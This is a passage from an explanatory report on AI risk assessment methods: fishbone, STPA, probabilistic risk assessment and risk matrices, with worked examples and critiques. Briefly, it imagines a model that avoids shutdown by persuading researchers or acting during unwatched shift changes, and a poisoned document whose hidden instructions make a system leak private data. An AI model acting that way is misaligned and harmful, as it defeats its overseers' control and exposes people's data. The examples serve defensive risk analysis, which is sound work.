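This works well for the form and the database, but less well for the language model. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but can't easily break a modern AI model into such parts. The model remains a single part that can go wrong in an enormous number of ways. FMEA can also miss harm that occurs even though every part is working, as when a model writes a convincing scam for a criminal.

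The fishbone method, also called Ishikawa analysis, works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. As Koessler and Schuett describe it, the team writes the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws the main categories of causes as bones, for example equipment, people, environment and management. Within each category, the team keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, the event is a failed aircraft tyre. One cause under equipment is mismatched tyres, which happened because somebody replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

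One suggestion is that AI developers use a fishbone diagram before testing a dangerous model. The head could be "the model avoids being shut down", and the bones could include the model's abilities, the researchers and the test procedure. Under "researchers", the team might ask whether the model could persuade someone to leave it running. Under "procedure", the team might look for moments when nobody is watching, such as a change of shift.

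The fishbone method is quick, but a team that forgets a category misses the causes in it. The diagram also cannot show feedback, as when one developer's haste makes a competitor hurry, which puts more pressure on the first developer. Koessler and Schuett add that asking "why?" may only organise what people already know about subjects they have thought about for a long time.

### STPA applied to a customer-service agent

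System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts use it to identify which instructions in a system would be dangerous, and in what circumstances, even if every component works as designed. Koessler and Schuett class it as a technique for analysing risks, but it also finds hazards and does not require probabilities.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers' emails. The agent can look up orders, change delivery addresses and pay refunds of up to €200 without approval. A supervisor reads a log of its actions every morning and can suspend the agent.

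STPA begins with the losses the shop wants to prevent, such as paying money to fraudsters or revealing where a customer lives. The team then works out which states of the system could lead to those losses, such as the agent acting for someone other than the customer. Next, it draws a diagram of who controls what. The supervisor controls the agent, and the agent controls orders and payments. Information comes back through the order records and the morning log.

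The team then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take the action, take it when they shouldn't, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The table shows some results for the shop.

| Control action | Not taken | Taken wrongly | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a refund | A customer who returned a faulty cot gets no money | Somebody else receives the customer's refund | The agent pays before the warehouse has received the goods | The agent keeps paying refunds on the same order |
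| Agent changes an address | A parcel goes to a home the customer has left | A parcel goes to a stranger who knows the order number | The agent changes the address after the courier has left | Not applicable |
| Supervisor suspends the agent | The agent continues during a fraud | Nobody answers customers who report a dangerous product | The supervisor acts a day late | The supervisor restarts the agent before anyone has fixed the fault |

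In the last step, the team looks for possible causes of each of these. The repeated refunds could happen because the €200 limit applies to each payment, not each customer, so someone who asks for €190 five times gets €950. A search for broken parts would probably miss this problem, because the agent stayed within its limit, the payment system worked and the log is accurate. The supervisor reacts a day late because the log only arrives in the morning. The shop can now limit the total refunds per customer and alert the supervisor when refunds rise suddenly.

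It can do both without estimating how many fraudsters will try. But the table has 11 unsafe actions, and a real analysis might have hundreds. STPA does not show which to fix first if the shop cannot afford to fix them all.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues search for hazards and rate them in a single method, which adapts probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace accident sequences and estimate their probability. The adapted method favours breadth, because Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. A spreadsheet workbook guides assessors through the steps.

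Assessors start from four categories of "aspects". Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as biochemistry. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are what it can harm, namely individuals, society or the biosphere. Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, then individual hazards. The individual hazards listed are only examples, and assessors have to add those that apply to their system.

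Working through the aspects in turn helps assessors look beyond the hazards everyone is already discussing. It also draws attention to affordances. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frontier developers treat these less systematically than capabilities. For the shop, the power to pay refunds is an affordance. Without it, the model could not lose the shop's money this way, however capable it was.

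For each aspect, assessors use three techniques:

- In bottleneck analysis, they imagine the aspect at the highest level that is plausible for this system, keep everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For example, what could the shop's agent do if it had access to every customer's account?
- In competence and incompetence analysis, they look separately for harm from success and harm from failure. The agent might misread an order, but it might also be so persuasive that it talks customers out of refunds they are owed. Wisakanto and colleagues consider harms from competence harder to assess, because common tests look for errors, and they expect these harms to be larger.
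- In interaction analysis, they look for harm that needs two aspects together. This takes a lot of work, since 40 aspects form 780 pairs. For combinations of three or more, they advise using known and imagined threats instead of going through them all.

Assessors then write out a pathway with six elements from the system to the harm. The table illustrates these elements with an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, in which an attacker plants a document in the collection an AI system consults.

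| Element | Poisoned document |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can take in outside documents |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system adds the document to its collection |
| Propagation | The system retrieves the document while answering a routine question and follows the instructions |
| Hazard close to the harm | The system sends private data to an outsider |
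| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security |

"Propagation" covers how a risk spreads or changes between steps. In another example, biased medical diagnoses accumulate as a system treats more patients, then spread because other hospitals use similar models.

Assessors can trace a pathway forwards from an aspect, often with an event tree, or backwards from a harm, often with a fault tree. At the shop, assessors who trace forwards from outside documents will find the poisoned document. If they trace backwards from "a stranger knows where a customer lives", they might instead find that the agent sends order confirmations to any email address a caller gives it. If they find a pathway in only one direction, their search in the other direction had a gap.

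To rate a pathway, assessors estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone sends the shop's agent a poisoned document within a year, a 30% chance that the agent then follows it, and a 50% chance that this exposes enough data to cause $15 million of damage. The pathway's probability is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%. A test in which attackers got past a safeguard in 30% of attempts could be partial evidence for the 30% estimate for the second step.

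The workbook records likelihood and severity in bands instead of exact figures. Most of its nine likelihood levels span a factor of ten, and 9% falls in level 7, which runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with matching scales for money and other kinds of harm. The severity levels widen from a factor of 20 to more than 140 because Wisakanto and colleagues expect damage from AI to cascade through society. The $15 million leak is at severity level 1, which starts at $10 million. The workbook's risk matrix combines the leak's likelihood and severity levels into a risk level of 4, on a scale from 0 to 9.

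If assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the workbook uses the highest remaining estimate. For each group of aspects, it also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios rather than the average, so that many trivial scenarios can't hide a serious one. The final report contains the risk levels, a count of the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, and a log of the reasoning.

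It is not yet clear how well the method works. The workbook in Wisakanto and colleagues' paper was an early version in its first user tests. Expert reviewers liked the two-way tracing and the way it breaks up complicated scenarios, but Wisakanto and colleagues leave the questions of how many hazards it covers and how consistent its results are for future studies. They also acknowledge that a thorough assessment takes substantial resources, that the ratings for new kinds of harm are subjective, and that assessors may fixate on the examples they are given.

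### Testing a list for gaps

Comparing a list of hazards with other lists can reveal gaps. On average, the documents in the MIT repository cover 8 of its 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 19. A company that relied on a typical document would start without two-thirds of the subdomains. The repository itself is harder to check this way because it is compiled from other lists. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it may lack risks its sources overlooked. For example, only 5% of the documents mention risks from interactions between AI systems, although companies increasingly use agents in teams.

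Two teams can also search the same system separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards at the online shop and the other finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If the teams worked independently, it has probably found about half of all the hazards, which makes a total of about 100. Together they have found 70, so about 30 are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For hazards, the estimate is usually too low, because both teams notice the obvious ones and may have learned from the same catalogues, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would.

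A third test checks the list against incidents that happened after it was finished. If a new incident does not fit any entry, the list had a gap. But vague entries pass this test too easily. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers nearly every mistake an AI system can make, so the repeated refunds would have fit it, but it would not have helped anyone prevent them. A fairer test is whether an entry was specific enough to suggest a safeguard.

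These tests reveal little about events without precedent, so Koessler and Schuett recommend scenario analysis for those. A team chooses a few forces that will shape the future, such as how strictly governments regulate AI and whether developers publish their models, and combines their possible outcomes into scenarios. Two forces with two outcomes each give four scenarios, and the team looks for risks in each. Koessler and Schuett caution that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, so companies should not treat them as forecasts. A scenario can still serve as a warning if events begin to follow it.

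Wisakanto and colleagues separate risks that people understand but have overlooked from risks that nobody understands or suspects. Going through a taxonomy helps with the overlooked ones. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their method cannot fully deal with the unsuspected ones, and neither can any other current method.

A long list can also make people feel safer than they are. Ziosi and colleagues report Koessler and Schuett's worry that taxonomies look more complete than they are. Test results can have the same effect. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, it may still be able to do it when asked another way. Listing a safeguard such as "output filter" next to a hazard can be falsely reassuring too, because many safeguards for frontier AI are so new that there is little evidence of how well they work in practice.

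Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register include the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and any later changes. A reader can then see, for example, that the shop's team never considered attacks by its own employees. Without that note, the reader might assume the team had looked for such attacks and found none.

### Splitting a hazard changes its rating

Even two lists that cover the same hazards can lead to different ratings if one divides them more finely. The shop rated its data leak at 9% a year, which is in the band from 1% to 10%. Suppose the team replaces this entry with ten, one for each kind of document the agent reads, such as customers' emails, returns forms and suppliers' product sheets. If the ten are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.9% and falls into the band below, from 0.1% to 1%.

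The chance of a leak is still about 9%, but the ratings have gone down. In the matrix of Wisakanto and colleagues, a $15 million leak falls from risk level 4 to level 3. Reporting the highest level does not correct this, because all ten scenarios are at level 3. Their count of scenarios at each level would show ten entries instead of one, but a reader would have to notice that all ten lead to the same leak.

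If each probability band spans a factor of ten, splitting a hazard into ten equal parts always puts each part one band lower. Splitting it in two is enough if its probability is near the bottom of its band. For example, if a band starts at 1%, a 1.6% hazard becomes two 0.8% hazards in the band below. Merging hazards can raise the rating. A company that combines ten unrelated 0.9% hazards under "misuse" gets one entry with a higher rating than any of them had.

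Companies can lower their risk ratings without making anything safer, even by accident, because the EU Code of Practice lets them decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. A conscientious company that writes 50 detailed scenarios may end up with lower ratings than a careless one that writes five.

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose a level of detail from the taxonomy beforehand and record it in a code on the report. This makes assessments easier to compare, but assessors still decide how many scenarios to write for each aspect. A more direct solution is to add up the probabilities of all the scenarios that lead to the same harm before choosing a band, with a correction if several could happen in the same year. This requires numerical probabilities, because there is no rule for adding ratings such as "unlikely".

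The detailed entries are still worth keeping, because the shop needs different safeguards for emails from strangers than for product sheets from suppliers. It can list the ten routes separately for the staff who have to block them, but rate the leak only once, at 9%.

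## How a risk matrix is built and used for AI

A risk matrix is a grid that combines a risk's likelihood and severity into one risk level. Organisations use it to decide which of their listed risks to deal with first. The method is old and very common, and most guidance on AI risk recommends it or, like the EU Code of Practice, allows it.

### Building the grid

Suppose an AI developer sells access to its model and also uses it as a chatbot that answers customers' questions about refunds. The developer wants to compare three risks: the chatbot might give wrong refund advice, customers' data might leak, and somebody might use the model to help carry out a catastrophic attack.

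The developer first chooses a time horizon, in this case one year, because a likelihood means little without one. If the chance of a leak is 20% each year, the chance of at least one leak in five years is about 67%, assuming the years are independent. The developer also has to decide whose losses count, and it includes everyone's, since an attack would mostly harm people who have nothing to do with the company.

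Next, it divides likelihood and severity into bands. The bands here are illustrative.

| Level | Likelihood in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 50% to 90% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 90% | Over $10 million |

The developer then gives each of the 25 cells a risk level, commonly by multiplying the two band numbers and grouping the products. Here, 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 9 is medium, 10 to 14 is high, and 15 or more is very high. Organisations usually colour the cells from green to red.

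| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, medium | 10, high | 15, very high | 20, very high | 25, very high |
| 4 | 4, low | 8, medium | 12, high | 16, very high | 20, very high |
| 3 | 3, low | 6, medium | 9, medium | 12, high | 15, very high |
| 2 | 2, low | 4, low | 6, medium | 8, medium | 10, high |
| 1 | 1, low | 2, low | 3, low | 4, low | 5, medium |

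Now the developer can place its three risks.

| Risk | Likelihood in a year | Loss | Likelihood × severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund advice | 95% | $50,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 | High |
| Data leak | 20% | $2 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | High |
| Catastrophic misuse | 0.5% | $100 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | Medium |

Finally, the developer needs to decide how to handle each level of risk. It might accept low risks and review them once a year, give each medium risk to a manager, require an executive's signature for high risks, and stop any product with a very high one. As with any risk criteria, the developer should write these rules down before placing the risks in the matrix. Under these rules, the refund advice and the leak go to an executive. The misuse goes to a manager, although its expected loss of $500 million a year is by far the largest of the three.

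The developer can use the same grid to see how much a safeguard would lower a risk's score. If a second check on the chatbot's answers cut the chance of wrong refund advice from 95% to 40%, the score would fall from 10 to 6, which is medium. If the developer deleted old customer records so that a leak would cost only $500,000, the leak's score would fall from 12 to 9, also medium.

### Matrices for catastrophic risks

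A matrix doesn't have to treat likelihood and severity symmetrically, as multiplication does. Koessler and Schuett suggest that developers of advanced AI give more weight to severity, because the likelihood of a catastrophe is so uncertain. They would add a severity level called "global" above "catastrophic". A global risk with a middling likelihood could then have the highest priority, while a risk two severity levels lower might get only the second-highest, even if it were almost certain to happen. The developer in the example could go further and rate every cell in the last column "very high", so that the misuse would stop the product however unlikely it was.

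A developer can also replace likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how exposed a system is to a threat. Instead of guessing at a probability such as 0.5%, the team asks whether the system has safeguards against misuse and how well they work, then rates its vulnerability as low, medium or high. Koessler and Schuett describe this as an emerging approach for rare and very uncertain risks. Vulnerability is easier to assess from tests than likelihood, but the rating doesn't show how many people will try to misuse the model.

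Their other suggestion is to rate the sources of a catastrophe separately. A team that can't estimate the chance of a terrorist attack with a new pathogen may still be able to judge how easily users could get past each of the model's safeguards.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue written so that people drafting standards could copy text from it. It describes a more conventional matrix for general-purpose AI. In its example, likelihood runs from under 1% to over 90%, and severity runs from a mild inconvenience to a death or more than $10 million of damage. The score is likelihood multiplied by severity.

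These bands give one death and a million deaths the same severity. This may be reasonable for a company whose worst plausible accident is a single death, but it's a poor fit for general-purpose models, which people might use to build weapons. The scale from Wisakanto and colleagues goes up to 500 million deaths and does distinguish one death from a million.

Any scale that covers several kinds of harm also contains value judgements. The example from Gipiškis and colleagues puts a death in the same band as $10 million of damage. Koessler and Schuett note that there is no single correct way to make such comparisons, and that people building a matrix may disagree about them. It is probably better to debate these comparisons while defining the bands than while rating a particular product.

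### The UK and EU guidance

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is for public bodies that buy, build or use AI. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and 1 to 5 for impact, then multiply the two scores. Likelihood runs from "rare", under 5%, to "almost certain", over 80%. The financial impact scale runs from losses under £10,000 to losses over £1 million. Other impact scales cover harms such as downtime, staff turnover and complaints.

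The wrong refund advice would still score 10 and the misuse 5. The leak could score either 10 or 15. Its loss of $2 million, or about £1.5 million, has the top impact score of 5, but the toolkit's table includes 20% in both the second and third likelihood bands. The table also doesn't specify a time period, so two departments could give the same system different scores if one considered the next year and the other the system's whole lifetime.

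The impact scales depend on who bears the loss. A £150,000 loss caused by an AI system scores 3 ("moderate") if it falls on a department and 5 ("catastrophic") if it falls on citizens. This seems defensible for a public service, though the toolkit doesn't explain the difference. Where a risk has several outcomes, the team can use the highest impact score or a weighted combination. For example, if an error costs the department £150,000, which scores 3, and raises complaints by 10%, which scores 5, the overall impact is 5 by the first method and 4 by the second with equal weights.

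Departments compare the result with their risk appetite, or how much risk they are willing to take. The toolkit calls risk appetite the hardest part to define and offers sample definitions at five levels, from "averse" to "eager", in nine areas such as security and fairness. For example, a department that is "cautious" about legal risk accepts only projects with "little chance of a successful legal challenge". The samples use words instead of scores, so the department still has to decide whether a score of 12 is too high.

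The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a smaller grid with no numbers. In its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), severity means the effect on the people whose data an institution processes.

| Severity | Unlikely | Low likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
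| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

The guidance describes risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, but the grid doesn't follow that formula. If the levels on each side are numbered from 1 to 4, an almost certain harm of very limited severity and an unlikely harm of very significant severity both have a product of 4, yet the grid rates the first "medium" and the second "very high". This extra weight on severity is the kind Koessler and Schuett propose, and it would give a catastrophic misuse the highest rating.

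The grid has no middle likelihood, so an institution would have to call a 20% chance of a leak either "low" or "high". If the leak's severity is "significant", a "low" likelihood makes the risk "high" and a "high" likelihood makes it "very high". The EDPS leaves institutions to define these words. It also lists risks of AI systems without rating them, on the grounds that their likelihood and severity depend too much on how an institution uses a system.

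### Matrices for fundamental rights

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI, such as public bodies, to assess its effects on fundamental rights, but it doesn't specify how to rate those effects. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes a method that uses several small matrices.

The first matrix combines the probability of an adverse outcome with exposure, meaning how much of the group at risk it could affect, to give the likelihood. The second combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome and reverse it, to give the severity. A third combines likelihood and severity into a risk level for one right, and the assessors repeat the process for each right the system might affect.

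Suppose a health service uses AI to decide which patients see a specialist first, and the system may overlook people with a rare disease. The assessors think this is fairly improbable, but it would affect nearly everyone with the disease, so they might rate the likelihood "high". The gravity is very high because patients could miss treatment. If doctors would notice quickly and could easily move the patients up the list, the effort needed to correct the error would be low, and the assessors might rate the severity "high" instead of "very high". They have to use their judgement because Mantelero wants experts to design the matrix for each case and record their choices.

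Exposure is relative to the group at risk, not to the whole population. Mantelero contrasts this with HUDERIA, a method the Alan Turing Institute proposed to the Council of Europe, in which anything from 1 to 10,000 affected people falls in the lowest band. A system that discriminated against all 5,000 people with a rare disease in a country would therefore get the lowest rating for scale. The relative measure corrects this, but it would give harm to all 50 members of a small group a higher exposure rating than harm to half of a group of a million.

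HUDERIA also ties gravity to duration, so that a "catastrophic" harm is always irreversible and a "serious" one is always temporary. Mantelero objects that a serious harm can be irreversible too. Rating gravity separately from the effort needed to reverse a harm avoids the problem. For example, a classroom robot's discriminatory language may be grave, but a teacher can correct it.

Mantelero uses words instead of numbers because discrimination can't be measured the way temperature can. The suggested grid is four by four, partly so that assessors have no middle level to choose whenever they are unsure. Mantelero also rejects a total score across rights, because strong protection of one right doesn't make up for harm to another. If a credit-scoring system discriminated against some applicants but protected their data very well, averaging the two ratings would make the discrimination look less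 serious.

### How people read "unlikely"

A risk matrix that uses words for its ratings works only if those who write the ratings and those who read them understand the words in the same way. Much of the evidence on this comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings, such as a probability under 10% for "very unlikely".

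Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how people understood the IPCC's probability terms. They asked 223 students and other volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group had no guidance, and a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a range of percentages next to each term within the sentence, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one.

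The table compares the median estimates of the first two groups with those of the last two.

| Term | IPCC meaning | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the typical reader didn't distinguish "very unlikely" from "unlikely". Readers also disagreed with each other, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The separate table of definitions helped only a little. When readers gave the lowest and highest probabilities a term could mean, their ranges fitted the IPCC's definitions 6% of the time without the table and 14% with it. Putting the numbers in the sentence worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with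 53% without the numbers.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study, which collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning, and 40% did when readers saw the numbers.

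These volunteers were mostly members of the public reading about the climate. Risk managers who use the same matrix every week may well do better, but a company's directors may see its matrix only once or twice a year. AI guidance also uses the words inconsistently. "Unlikely" means 5% to 20% in the UK toolkit and under 33% for the IPCC, while the EDPS gives it no number. A director who reads it as 33%, like the typical volunteer, would be thinking of a risk one level higher on the UK scale.

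The obvious remedy is to print the percentages beside the word every time, as in "unlikely (5% to 20%)". An organisation can also choose bands that fit how people already use the words. Budescu and colleagues derived such bands from American answers and tested them on answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of interpretations fitted the new bands, against 26% for the IPCC's, so most interpretations still fell outside them.

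### Why organisations keep using matrices

Risk matrices are quick to use, and staff need little training to place a risk on one. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend them to AI companies, partly because they let a company compare catastrophic risks with financial or legal ones and show the result to its leaders and auditors on one page.

They also give people from different departments something to discuss. If an engineer rates the likelihood of a leak 2 and a lawyer rates it 4, they can see that they disagree and ask why. The engineer may know about a safeguard, and the lawyer about a similar company that had a leak last year. Rough categories also let people agree on a rating when they can't agree on a number. Experts who put the chance of a leak at 12% and 45% would both choose level 3 on the developer's grid. Budescu and colleagues see a similar advantage in the IPCC's verbal terms,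 but they suspect that readers often disagree more about what a term means than the IPCC's authors did about the probability.

The most important reason for AI is probably the shortage of data. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* warns that there is little historical data for estimating likelihood, and suggests combining the available data with expert judgement, tests of the model and trials with users. The EDPS notes that the measurements needed for a quantitative assessment are often hard to collect.

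However, a matrix doesn't always need less information than a calculation. The developer used estimates of 20% and $2 million to place the leak on its grid, and it could have multiplied them to get an expected loss of $400,000 a year. The matrix saves work mainly when staff can agree on a band without first estimating a figure.

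## Why risk matrices misrank risks

On the AI developer's grid, the data leak scored 12, the wrong refund advice 10 and the catastrophic misuse 5. The leak's expected loss is $400,000 a year, and the refund advice's is $47,500. The misuse ranked last even though its expected loss is $500 million a year, 1,250 times the leak's.

The developer filled in the grid correctly, so the fault is in the method. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) gives the best-known mathematical account of the fault. It treats expected loss as the true size of a risk. Kaplan and Garrick thought expected loss left too much out, but here it leaves out the danger of a single ruinous loss, and including that danger would make the misuse look even worse.

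### Ties, reversals and wasted money

A risk matrix cannot reliably rank most pairs of risks. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, a two-by-two grid divides each at 0.5, and risks are spread evenly across the grid. Any risk in the "high" cell has a larger expected loss than any risk in the "low" cell. But a "medium" risk can have a larger or smaller expected loss than a high or low one, and two risks in the same cell get the same rating. Only one random pair in eight combines a high risk with a low one, so a reader can be sure of the order only for those pairs. Cox calls this poor resolution and says a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of pairs, for example less than 10%.

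Range compression means giving the same rating to risks whose real sizes differ greatly. The cell that holds the developer's leak covers everything from a 10% chance of losing $1 million to a 50% chance of losing $10 million. The expected losses at those two corners are $100,000 and $5 million, and both score 12.

Matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, in which one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the bigger spill gets the higher risk level. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. In Krisper's own example, the rare event gets too low a score. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every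 six months. On a four-by-four grid the car scores 6 and the plane 4, although the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car at about 100 litres, which seems to be a slip, but the order is the same.)

Cox adds that organisations can't allocate money effectively from the ratings alone. Suppose the developer can afford only one of two equally priced safeguards. The first cuts the chance of a leak from 20% to 11%, which saves an expected $180,000 a year but leaves the score at 12, because both probabilities are in the same band. The second cuts the chance of wrong refund advice from 95% to 89%, which saves an expected $3,000 a year but lowers the score from 10 to 8 and the risk level from high to medium. A manager whose job is to reduce the number of high risks would buy the second.

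The inputs are ambiguous too, because a single risk can have several possible outcomes. A leak might have a 90% chance of costing $500,000 and a 10% chance of costing $15 million. Its severity is 3 if the team rates the most likely outcome, 4 if it rates the average ($1.95 million), and 5 if it rates the worst case. If the likelihood is 3, people who agree on all these facts could still rate the leak medium, high or very high.

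### The few grids that are consistent

Some of these faults depend on how an organisation colours its grid, so Cox looked for conditions that a reasonable grid should meet. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that explains the proofs, sets out three. Green usually marks the lowest risk level and red the highest.

- Weak consistency: every red risk has a larger expected loss than every green risk.
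- Betweenness: a risk that grows steadily in likelihood and severity can't jump from green to red without passing through a level in between.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal expected loss have the same colour. No grid can achieve this completely, because lines of equal expected loss are curved and the borders of cells are straight. Cox therefore requires it only for red and green.

Weak consistency alone rules out many designs. For example, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell and a red cell both cover likelihoods from 0.5 to 1, but the green cell covers severities below 0.5 and the red cell covers those above. A green risk with a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.36, while a red risk with a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 0.6 has an expected loss of only 0.30.

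A red cell can't be in the lowest row or column either. Risks there can have a likelihood or severity close to zero, so some of them are smaller than some green risks. A weakly consistent grid with red and green cells therefore needs at least one more colour.

Only one colouring of a 3×3 grid with equal bands and three colours meets all three conditions, and the same is true of a 4×4 grid. Krisper reports two for a 5×5 grid. The table shows the 3×3 colouring and the range of expected losses each cell covers.

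| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 0.33 | Severity 0.33 to 0.67 | Severity 0.67 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 to 1 | Green, 0 to 0.33 | Yellow, 0.22 to 0.67 | Red, 0.44 to 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Green, 0 to 0.22 | Yellow, 0.11 to 0.44 | Yellow, 0.22 to 0.67 |
| 0 to 0.33 | Green, 0 to 0.11 | Green, 0 to 0.22 | Green, 0 to 0.33 |

Even the best possible 3×3 grid can reverse the order of two risks, because although red and green no longer overlap, yellow overlaps with both. A 30% chance of the largest possible loss is green, with an expected loss of 0.30, while a 35% chance of a loss about a third as large is yellow, with an expected loss of only 0.12.

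The developer's grid narrowly fails weak consistency. It scores a 0.99% chance of losing $9.9 million as 4, which is low, and a 91% chance of losing $101,000 as 15, which is very high, although the first has the larger expected loss (about $98,000, against $92,000). Changing the cell for unlikely losses of $1 million to $10 million from low to medium would fix this. It would not correct the ranking of the catastrophic misuse, because weak consistency places no limit on how large a medium risk can be.

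The developer could instead adopt the 3×3 pattern in the table, with a severity scale that runs from zero to $100 billion in three equal bands. The refund advice and the leak would then fall in the lowest severity band, and the misuse in the lowest likelihood band, so all three would be green. The grid would no longer put them in the wrong order, but it would rate them all the same.

### When a coin toss does better

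Cox's most damaging result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Take the two-by-two grid again, with both scales running from 0 to 1 and values up to 0.5 counting as low. A risk is "low" if both values are low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise. Now suppose that the likelihood p and the consequence c of every risk on the list always add up to 0.75:

p = 0.75 − c

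Since p = 0.75 − c, the expected loss p × c equals c(0.75 − c). In the "low" cell, p and c are both at most 0.5, so c must be between 0.25 and 0.5. The expected loss is 0.125 at both ends of that range and rises to about 0.141 in the middle. In the two "medium" cells, c is either below 0.25 or above 0.5, and the expected loss is always less than 0.125. The "high" cell is empty because two values above 0.5 can't add up to 0.75. Every risk rated low therefore has a larger expected loss than every risk rated medium.

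If 1 stands for a loss of $1 million, a 35% chance of losing $400,000 is a low risk, with an expected loss of $140,000. A 5% chance of losing $700,000 is a medium risk, with an expected loss of $35,000. An organisation that follows the matrix would deal with the second risk first, although its expected loss is a quarter as large.

If the risks are evenly spaced along this line, four in nine random pairs combine a risk rated low with one rated medium. The matrix ranks all of these pairs wrongly, while a coin toss would get half of them right. This is what Cox means by calling matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The same reversal occurs for any total between 0.5 and 1, not just 0.75. If likelihood only tends to fall as severity rises, rather than following an exact straight line, the matrix will get some pairs right and may do better than a coin.

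More severe risks are often less frequent. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk management itself helps to create this pattern, because organisations work hardest to make the most serious events rare. A company's list of risks will then contain frequent small problems and rare large ones.

### Rare catastrophes and open-ended bands

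The developer's list follows this pattern, with refund errors almost every day and a catastrophic attack that may never happen. Its grid adds to the problem because the bands at the edges are open-ended. The "over $10 million" band includes both $11 million and $100 billion, and the "under 1%" band includes both 0.5% and one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $11 million therefore gets the same score as the misuse, even though its expected loss is about one cent.

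The oil industry has run into the same problem. A summary by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel describes a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss would be treated like one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. An oil company can at least look up what past blowouts cost, but developers of frontier AI have no such record for the worst harms on their lists, and those harms could be larger.

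Adding more severity bands is not enough to correct the ranking. Suppose the developer continues its scale in steps of ten, so that level 5 ends at $100 million and level 9 covers losses from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The misuse would then score 1 × 9 = 9, still behind the refund advice at 10 and the leak at 12. The severity rank goes up by one each time the loss goes up tenfold, so at the same likelihood, a loss ten thousand times larger raises the rank from 5 to 9 and the score less than doubles.

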